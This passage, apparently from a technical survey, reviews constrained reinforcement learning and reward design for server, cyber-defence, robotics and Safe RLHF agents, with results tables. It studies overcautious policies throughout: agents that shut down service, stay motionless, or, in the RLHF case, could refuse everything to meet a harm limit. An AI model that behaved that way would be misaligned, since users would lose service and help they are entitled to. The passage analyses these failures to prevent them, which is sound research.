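λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c(π) − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a speed set by η.

Suppose an agent running the example server always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, λ. While the server is on, breaches exceed the limit of 0.02 by 0.03, so λ rises by 0.03η per round. Once λ passes 20, the agent switches the server off, and λ falls by 0.02η per round until it is below 20 again. Over many rounds, the server is on two-fifths of the time, which is the right average, but each round's policy is either always on or always off. A designer who stops training at a random round therefore has a 60 per cent chance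 of getting the shutdown policy.

In practice, the policy also takes time to respond. Belouadah and colleagues describe a lag in which an agent breaks the limit while the multiplier is small and becomes too cautious once it has grown large. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out that under a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall, because costs cannot be negative. If the multiplier grows too large, the agent stays too cautious.

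Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, considers only policies close to the current one at each update and picks the feasible policy with the highest reward. If none of them is feasible, it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward.

Wagner and colleagues use a two-step problem to show how this can go wrong under a cost limit of zero. If the agent is running a server, it first decides whether to open the server, and earns a reward if it does. It then either admits everyone, which has a cost, or admits only known customers, which does not. The best policy is to open the server and admit only known customers. Early in training, however, the agent sometimes admits everyone, so opening the server more often would raise the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of opening it. An agent that initially opens the server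 half the time can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

### Training under a limit of zero

An alternative method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy. The agent can use the rest of the update to improve its reward. Setting β = 1 gives CPO. Wagner and colleagues, who proposed the method, proved that with β below 1 and finitely many states and actions, an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward achievable at that cost. The practical version blends the best step for reward with the best step for cost.

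They tested SB-TRPO on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks developed from OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym. In five tasks, a small robot called Point or Car had to reach a goal, push a box or drive in circles without touching hazards or leaving a safe area. In the other two, the robots Hopper and Swimmer had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All ten baselines had a cost limit of zero, and each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for SB-TRPO, CPO and a baseline that uses a multiplier.

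| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 13 / 18 |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −0.65 / 9.3 |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.21 / 6.3 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | 0.11 / 17 |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | 0.29 / 16 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 0.0003 | 880 / 0 | 160 / 2.1 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.016 | 21 / 6.3 |

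CPO earned a negative reward on five of the seven tasks. In the Goal tasks, the reward depends on the robot's progress towards the goal, so CPO did worse than a robot that never moved, which would earn about zero. Videos show its Car robot keeping away from the area that contained the goal and the hazards. Its Swimmer sometimes stayed in place or went backwards. These policies are close to shutdown, even though the reward in every task was for performing the task.

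SB-TRPO was more useful but not always safer. It completed 68 per cent of Point Goal episodes without a violation, compared with 86 per cent for CPO. No method came close to the required 100 per cent on the harder tasks, so a designer who could accept no violations could not use any of them there.

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the baselines with a limit of 15. The results below use their measure of safe reward, which scores any episode with a violation as zero.

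| Method and limit | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, limit 0 | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |
| CPO, limit 15 | 8.3 | 54% | 0.29 | 69% |
| C-TRPO, limit 0 | 0.54 | 97% | −2.2 | 88% |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 11 | 69% | 1.2 | 66% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |

On Point Goal, C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, came close to SB-TRPO when the limit was relaxed. Much of the useless caution on that task therefore came from applying a limit of zero to algorithms designed for positive limits. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO had a real advantage, since C-TRPO earned more reward only with violations in almost a third of episodes. On Swimmer Velocity, a limit of 15 was so loose that all four baselines had a violation in nearly every episode.

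### Training under a positive limit

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, is meant to stop the swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. It keeps the multiplier but adds an extra correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The more sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy, the smaller the correction, because a large one would overshoot.

They compared CSPO with eleven baselines on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows return, followed by cost, for six of the tasks.

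| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |

Neither of the older methods collapsed into inactivity on these tasks, and most of CSPO's gains over them are modest. CSPO's main advantage is that it stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. It did not always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it earned 2,008, while the baseline FOCOPS earned 2,871 with a cost of 20.3, also within the limit. CSPO also used different strength settings for the driving and running tasks, so it still needs some tuning.

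A limit on expected cost may be part of the difficulty. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) argues that such a limit describes safety only in aggregate, and that the agent has less to learn from as violations become rarer. The paper's method, CCPO, instead learns a measure of how likely the current situation is to lead to a violation later. When the best policy change for reward conflicts with the best one for safety, CCPO removes the parts of the two changes that oppose each other.

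CCPO was tested on a simulated car that had to brake before an obstacle without braking harder or longer than necessary. It stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its cost was on average 1.05 per cent above the optimum. Three baselines each failed to stop in time from at least one position. A fourth, CPO, always stopped in time, but its cost was 39.44 per cent above the optimum. CPO's result is a milder version of the same problem, since it was safe but performed the task poorly.

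### A floor under availability

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) places the constraint on service instead. Several computers, called nodes, run copies of the same web service, and clients accept an answer only when enough copies return it. The service stays correct as long as at most f nodes have crashed or been compromised by an attacker.

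Each node has a controller that replaces its copy with a clean one when the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold, as in their earlier stopping problem. A central controller decides whether to add nodes. It solves a CMDP:

minimize the average number of nodes, subject to average availability ≥ ε

Availability here is the share of time when at most f nodes have failed. A node under an attacker's control counts as failed even if it still answers requests, so the floor on availability rules out both shutting down and leaving intruders alone. Because the floor applies to the long-run average, it also prevents the delayed shutdown that discounting allows.

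Hammar and Stadler proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is a random mixture of two rules. Each rule adds a node when the number of healthy nodes is at or below a threshold, and the two thresholds may differ. Their linear program found the solution within two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

The full system, TOLERANCE, was tested against ten types of intrusion. The table shows availability when the service started with three nodes. The columns give the longest time a node could go without recovery, measured in one-minute time steps.

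| Strategy | 15 steps | 25 steps | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recover on a fixed schedule | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Fixed schedule, add nodes after many alerts | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Never recover or add nodes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On average, TOLERANCE began recovery about a minute and a half after an intrusion, compared with about six minutes for the 15-step schedule. It also recovered nodes more often, in 9 per cent of steps versus 6.5 per cent.

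Most of the improvement probably came from this faster recovery, not from the availability floor. Hammar and Stadler found that adjusting the number of nodes helps mainly when nodes crash often. They also warn that an attacker could trigger needless recoveries by causing false alerts. The floor does not cover confidentiality, so an intruder could quickly copy data from one node without lowering availability, as long as the other nodes kept working.

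The theorem assumes that some policy can reach the floor, and Hammar and Stadler suggest adjusting ε until one can. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) states that a later version, in which the attacker also chooses a strategy, can ensure any chosen level of availability. But no strategy can do this if the attacker is strong enough and there are too few nodes.

### A limit on harmful answers

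*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a CMDP to a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, usually using a single score for both helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues instead asked people to judge the two separately and trained a model of each. The helpfulness model provides the reward. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, and the language model's average cost must stay at or below a limit.

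The limit was originally meant to apply to the cost of every answer, but it applies to the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. Very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

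Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Between rounds, researchers looked for new prompts that would make it misbehave. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model higher than the original, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess.

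A model that refused everything would satisfy the limit. Dai and colleagues recognized that a refusal can be safe but unhelpful, and they wanted a model willing to respond. The large gain in helpfulness is evidence that the model did not refuse most prompts. But their main results do not count refusals separately, and many of the test prompts were about harmful topics, so the results do not show how often the model refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

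They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. Changing the multiplier during training may help an imperfect learner find a better policy. The zero duality gap suggests that some fixed weight would have come close, since limits and weights describe the same trade-offs, but the theorem concerns the best possible policies. Not all later researchers think an adjustable multiplier is necessary, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

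### Choosing a limit

Wagner and colleagues object that in a CMDP, a positive limit on serious harm is as arbitrary as a weight. They argue that the choice of limit reflects an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk, and that in practice designers tune it until training works. The level of violation an agent needed in order to learn ranged from well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. These numbers depend on the algorithm and the neural network as well as the task, so they are a poor measure of how much harm anyone would accept.

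The usual reply is that people can state a limit in units they already use. This works well for availability, because an operator who has promised customers 99.9 per cent can use that figure as the floor without choosing a weight. It works less well for the other limits in these studies. In Safe RLHF, for example, the limit is a score from a learned model, and no operator has an independent reason to choose one value over another.

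A limit on breaches can be stated in familiar units, but an acceptable limit may leave little service. If each step of the server example is a day, a limit of 0.02 allows about seven breaches a year. An operator who would accept only one breach a year could run the server for just 20 days a year. The calculation shows that the operator needs a more secure server, since no limit would give both good service and few breaches.

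A designer can use the multiplier to check a limit after solving the problem. For the example server, a limit of 0.02 implies that preventing one breach is worth 20 units of service. If the designer counts a breach as only 10 units, the limit is too strict, and the designer could raise it until the server stays on. If a breach is as bad as losing 40 units, the limit is too loose, and the right choice is to switch the server off.

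## Whether the remedies transfer to other environments

Designers usually set up a remedy in one environment, often a simulator, and then rely on it in another. The transfer can fail in two ways, and either can happen without the other. A policy trained in the first environment may behave badly in the second, or the reward design may stop working, so that an agent trained afresh in the second environment learns to shut the system down.

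Suppose the designer of the example server sets a limit of 0.02 breaches per step. With a breach chance of 0.05, the trained agent keeps the server on 40 per cent of the time. If the breach chance rises to 0.2 and nobody retrains the agent, it still keeps the server on 40 per cent of the time, which results in 0.08 breaches per step, four times the limit. An agent retrained under the same limit meets the limit but keeps the server on only 10 per cent of the time.

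Most studies test only whether a policy transfers, because the goal is to avoid retraining. They provide little evidence about whether the reward would still rule out shutdown for a new agent.

### The example server with a higher breach chance

The table shows what a newly trained agent does under each remedy when the chance of a breach rises from 0.05 to 0.2 and the designer changes nothing else.

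| Remedy | Setting | Breach chance 0.05 | Breach chance 0.2 | What the designer must supply again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability penalty | w = 1 | Always on | Always off | Nothing, if w is the true value of service |
| CMDP with a limit on breaches | 0.02 per step | On 40% of the time | On 10% of the time | The limit, if 10% is too little service |
| CMDP with a floor under service | 0.9 per step | On 90%, with 0.045 breaches per step | On 90%, with 0.18 breaches per step | The floor, if service is no longer worth the risk |
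| Impact regularizer (AUP) | λ = 6 | Always on | Always off | λ, which must now exceed 20 instead of 5 |

The threshold for AUP rises because switching off now avoids a loss of 2 per step, a discounted total of 20 at γ = 0.9, while the agent incurs the penalty for a reversible outage only once.

The switch from on to off under the availability penalty is correct if a unit of service is worth 1 to the designer. Each step with the server on is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the server should be off. The floor of 0.9 forces the agent to keep running it, at an average loss of 0.9 per step.

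If a unit of service is worth 3, the server should stay on, and a weight of 1 now causes a shutdown failure. The designer could not have discovered this mistake in the original environment, because agents trained with weights of 1 and 3 behave identically there. With that environment's breach chance of 0.05, any weight above 0.5 keeps the server on.

The same limit on breaches also implies a different trade-off when the chance of a breach rises. Under a limit of 0.02, the agent gives up 20 units of service for each breach it prevents at the original chance, but only 5 at the higher chance. A designer who considers one breach as bad as losing 10 units of service would find the limit too strict in the first case and too loose in the second.

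AUP with λ = 6 happens to lead to the right choice when service is worth 1, but λ has no fixed relation to the value of service. With γ = 0.99 and the same λ, the agent would shut the server down at both breach probabilities.

The exact weight again matters less if the agent can also serve only known customers. At a breach chance of 0.2, serving only known customers is the best choice for any weight between 0.25 and about 3.2. Agents with weights of 1 and 3 would then both stay fully on in the original environment and serve only known customers in the riskier one.

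### From a simulator to a virtual network

Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders on 2 million steps in a simulator and then ran them, without retraining, on a network of 37 virtual machines. The trial consisted of 134 two-hour episodes. Five people experienced in reading security logs also did the defender's job.

Nyberg and colleagues used a guided attacker, which headed for the payroll machine, and an exploratory attacker, which chose machines more randomly and compromised more of them. When simulated users were at work, doing nothing had the lowest average cost against the guided attacker, at 2,883, compared with 5,812 for the better of the two learned policies, the one trained with faulty alerts. Against the exploratory attacker, the better policy had an average cost of 8,597, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing.

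That second result is uncertain because the learned policy's costs had a standard deviation of 4,745 and each combination of defender, attacker and users had only about eight episodes.

The published costs also show how much more expensive breaches would have to be before each defender did better than doing nothing. A defender breaks even when breaches cost m times as much as they do now, where

m = cost of defence / (breach cost when doing nothing − breach cost with the defender)

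For the better learned policy against the guided attacker with users present, m = 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655) ≈ 3.4. A value below 1 means the defender already does better than doing nothing.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, trained with faulty alerts | 1.25 | 3.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fixed rule, acts on every alert | 1.92 | 5.73 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
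| Learned policy, trained without faulty alerts | 2.63 | 8.13 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Human operators | – | 1.10 | – | 0.12 |

The two settings share the same reward and the same policies, but the better learned policy would be worthwhile in one only if the penalty for a breach were more than three times its current size. In the other, it would still be worthwhile if the penalty were 29 per cent smaller. These figures assume that the policies stay fixed, and an agent retrained with a larger penalty would act differently.

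The users made a large difference because their ordinary work sets off false alerts. The better policy had trained with a 1 per cent chance of a false alert for each type of attack step. On the virtual network, the rate was 1.7 per cent without users and 3.3 per cent with them. Adding users raised this policy's defence cost against the guided attacker from 1,541 to 4,157 while its breach cost barely changed, so it interrupted more work without preventing more harm. Better evidence would help more here than different weights, as with voting sensors in a reactor.

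The few human operators coped better with the change of attacker, since their average cost was almost the same against both attackers. But against the guided attacker, only one of the three did better than doing nothing.

Nyberg and colleagues did not train new agents on the virtual network, so the trial does not show whether the reward design transfers. Their ratings allow a rough estimate of when powering off a machine is worthwhile. The penalty for powering off the payroll machine is 5 per step, its availability rating. The penalty for an intruder on it is 7, the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. If we ignore the risk that the intruder spreads, powering the machine off is worthwhile when the chance of an intruder is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The web server has an availability rating of 2 and its other two ratings add up to 5, so its threshold is 40 per cent.

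These thresholds would be the same on any network with the same ratings, so this part of the design transfers. An agent still has to judge how likely it is that an intruder is present, and the false alerts made that harder.

The score also made a complete shutdown unattractive against either attacker. If each of the defender's 30-second checks counts as one step, keeping every machine within its reach powered off for two hours would have a defence cost of about 30,700, nearly three times the cost of doing nothing against the exploratory attacker. Yet with users present, the policy trained without faulty alerts had a defence cost of 12,456 against that attacker, about two-fifths that of a complete shutdown. A reward that rules out shutdown for a well-informed agent can still lead to a partial shutdown with a high defence cost when the agent acts on bad information.

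In the trial, the do-nothing policy also helped the researchers discover that a fault had left the attacker almost inactive for several rounds. They had credited the defenders with stopping the attacker until they found that doing nothing worked very well. After that, they ran the attacker without a defender at the start of each day to check that it still worked.

### Other networks and other attackers

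Many learned defenders cannot run on a network of a different size. In the CAGE 2 competition, the usual input to a defender is a list of 52 numbers, four for each of 13 machines, and each machine has its own set of actions. Adding a machine lengthens both the input and the list of actions, so the policy's neural network no longer fits them.

*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) avoided this by representing the computer network as a graph. Its policy applies the same small neural network to every machine and combines the result with information from neighbouring machines, so the number of machines can vary. Nyberg and Johnson trained the policy on one layout and tested it on that layout and six smaller ones. It worked on all seven without retraining and was sometimes optimal, but policies with the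 usual fixed input did better when trained on each layout separately.

Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller gap with another graph-based policy. When they added or removed user machines, the policy's median score stayed close to that of policies trained on each layout. Its worst episodes became worse on the layouts that differed most from the original, because the attacker more often disrupted the operational server. An average or median score could hide this loss of service.

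A change of attacker can matter as much as a change of network layout. The defenders in *Beyond CAGE* did worse on every kind of altered network, and they also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than those they had trained against.

The same study suggests that CAGE 2 is poorly suited to studying how a defender copes with false alerts. A defender that had no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced scored −54.7 in total, only 2.4 points better than the best ordinary entry from the study's team, which scored −57.1. Nyberg and Johnson note that the competition's official evaluation left out its simulated users. On Nyberg and colleagues' virtual network, by contrast, false alerts from ordinary users raised the better learned policy's total penalty against the guided attacker by about 80 per cent.

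For comparison, both graph-based studies used the same penalties to train new agents on other layouts. They compared the agents' scores but not the service users received, and CAGE 2 has no action that permanently switches off a machine. Good scores on a new layout are therefore little evidence that the penalties would deter an agent that could shut down the network.

### What the agent is able to do

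A reward with no service term can work well as long as the agent has no way to remove the service. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, rewarded their defender at each step with the share of machines that the attacker had not compromised:

R = (N − N_c) / N

N is the number of machines and N_c is the number compromised. Over 100 steps, the highest possible total is 100.

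The defender could either make one machine harder to attack or restore one machine to its original state. Symes Thompson and colleagues trained policies on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines, then tested them on other sizes. The average scores below are for two of the test sizes.

| Size of training networks | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.8 | 96.3 |
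| 20 machines | 93.8 | 96.2 |
| 40 machines | 92.8 | 96.3 |

The policies transferred well on average. One trained on 40 machines did score only 16.1 in its worst episode on 10 machines.

The reward would not transfer to a defender that can shut machines down. An agent that could power off the whole network in the first step would score close to 100, more than any of these averages. Switching off only the machine through which the attacker enters this simulator would probably score about as well, but the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer keeping the other machines running.

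The restore action could cause a similar problem. It carries no penalty here, unlike in CAGE 2, so a defender can restore a healthy machine whenever no other action is more useful. On a real network, these unnecessary restores would interrupt service for users.

Hicks and colleagues recommend giving agents a wide enough range of actions to learn useful strategies, and making each action correspond to something defenders can really do. The advice is sensible, but each new action may give the agent a new way to end the service. A designer who adds an action should check the reward again, even if the network and the attacker stay the same.

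The effect of an action may not be obvious from its name. Nyberg and colleagues at first allowed their defender to remove user accounts that an attacker had taken over. The attacker usually took the administrator's account, and removing that account broke the machine, so they dropped the action. A penalty on powering machines off would not have applied to this outage, because the defender had only removed an account.

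### Training new agents with the same reward

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained new agents on larger and larger networks without changing the reward. They used a modified version of CAGE 2 with critical servers for logins, databases and web pages. The ordinary reward did not account for these servers, so an agent trained on it alone never protected them.

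They then added a bonus during training for each action that protected a chosen attribute, such as availability. They compared this with an adaptive method that needs no further training. This method normally follows the policy trained on the ordinary reward, but when an attacker hits a critical server, it switches to a fixed rule that scores actions by how well they protect the attribute.

The table shows results for availability with a bonus of 3. The first two columns of results give the share of steps in which the agent chose a protective action. The last three give the loss under the ordinary reward, averaged per step because larger networks had longer episodes.

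| Machines | Protective actions, bonus | Protective actions, adaptive | Loss, no bonus | Loss, bonus | Loss, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89% | 52% | 2.9 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 31 | 87% | 52% | 3.5 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| 46 | 6% | 51% | 5.3 | 7.4 | 28.0 |
| 61 | 0% | 52% | 4.7 | 5.9 | 34.1 |

The bonus worked on the two smaller networks but failed almost completely on the largest. With half the bonus, the share of protective actions had already fallen to 20 per cent on the 31-machine network. The adaptive method kept the share of protective actions steady, but on the largest network it lost seven times as much per step, measured by the ordinary reward, as an agent with no bonus.

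The learning process, rather than the reward, may have caused the failure. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, the bonus became too rare or diluted for the agent to learn from. If so, the policy that maximizes the reward may still protect the servers, and a better learner might find it. Either way, the reward that worked on the small network did not produce the behaviour the operator intended on the larger one.

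The experiment is also only a partial test of an availability penalty. The bonus rewards actions that prevent or repair an attacker's damage to the critical servers, but it does not measure how much service users receive. One of the rewarded actions, restoring a server, interrupts that server's service for one step. The agent again has no shutdown action.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep learning while their environment changes. It extends the CMDP so that transition probabilities, rewards, costs and cost limits can all differ from task to task. The agent must stay within the limits on its current task and all earlier ones, without losing much of the reward it could earn on those earlier tasks. The designer must supply a cost limit for each task.

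In one test, a robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then went through the same three tasks again. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost was the mug's tilt angle.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores the cost | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC, fixed penalty on cost | 14% | 25,014 |
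| CPPO-PID, adjustable multiplier | 1% | 18,057 |

The method with the lowest safety cost completed almost none of the tasks. An arm can avoid tipping the mug by never moving, so a low cost here is weak evidence of skill. Costs also varied widely between runs and tasks.

CPO had a lower cost than PPO for most of its work, but it tipped the mug more often when the task changed from the tap to the button. The same thing happened the second time it reached the button task, although the rule about the mug had never changed. An agent that has learned to obey a constraint in one task may therefore violate it in the next, even when the constraint stays the same.

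Safe EWC provides a more direct test of a fixed weight. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered in earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues used the same factor of five for the arm and for a running robot that had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. The results differed greatly:

| Environment | Performance, PPO | Performance, Safe EWC | Cost, PPO | Cost, Safe EWC |
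|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Reward of 2,079 | Reward of 1,631 | 7,368 | 393 |
| Robot arm | 89% of tasks | 14% of tasks | 112,210 | 25,014 |

On the running robot, the penalty removed about 95 per cent of the cost and kept 78 per cent of the reward, but on the arm it prevented most of the useful work. One likely reason is that the two costs are measured in different units. The penalty is five times the cost in both environments. The runner's cost is 1 for each step above the speed limit, so the penalty is 5, while a mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so the penalty is 450 per step. The same factor did not set the same trade-off in both environments, though the units may not explain the whole result because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

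In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the effect of the availability factor also depended on the rest of the score. The factor ruled out shutdown in both events, but doing nothing was advantageous only in the final.

### Measuring the service that users receive

Many of these problems arise because the reward uses a substitute for service, such as a fixed penalty for restoring a machine, and the relation between the substitute and the service can change from one network to another. Suppose restoring a server takes it offline for one step and prevents 0.5 units of expected harm. With a fixed penalty of 1, the agent never restores the server. With a penalty of 0.01 for each user who loses a step of service, the agent restores a server with 2 users, where the penalty is 0.02, but not one with 200 users, where the penalty is 2. The designer does not need to change the reward for either server.

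Measuring service also catches outages that the designer did not foresee. If removing an administrator's account breaks a machine, for example, a measure of completed requests would register the lost service even if the designer had not listed account removal as a penalized action.

In the virtual network trial, the two kinds of score could diverge. Nyberg and colleagues counted a defence as active from when the defender sent the command. Some commands failed, for instance because a queue was full, so the score could include downtime that never happened. In an early version, the simulated users could also turn their machines back on after the defender had switched them off. A score based on commands would have kept counting an outage the users had already ended. The researchers removed this ability, although they remark that real people with poor security training behave in much the same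 way.

Some simulators already define service in a form that designers could reuse. According to Hicks and colleagues, PrimAITE, a simulator developed with support from the UK's defence laboratory, lets a designer specify which information exchanges the network must support. They also report that a project to move agents from PrimAITE to a system with real hardware had some success but required a great deal of engineering.

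But measuring service accurately does not show how much it is worth. Even if the designer of the example server measured service perfectly at both breach chances, the remedies would behave as they did in the first table. A weight of 1 would suit some services but not others. The operator has to supply the weight, or a floor that users have agreed to, and check it when the risk changes.

The measure of service may also fail to transfer, since simulated users may depend on different machines from the people on the real network. It can also lose its source of data. In the first version of Nyberg and colleagues' trial, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. A measure of service that relied on the same connection would have been cut off too. Recording on the users' side whether their requests succeed would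 avoid this.

A reward based on measured service should therefore transfer better than a penalty for particular actions, because it is closer to what the designer cares about and doesn't require a complete list of ways to cause an outage. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since none of these studies trained one agent with action penalties and another with measured service, gave both an off switch, and repeated the training on a different network.

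A simpler check is to calculate the scores of trivial strategies in each new environment before training anything, as Price and colleagues advise. For the example server with w = 1, staying on scores −0.5 per step at the original breach chance, and switching off scores −1. At the higher breach chance, staying on scores −2 and switching off still scores −1. The designer can therefore see that a new agent will shut the server down at the higher chance, and can decide whether it should.
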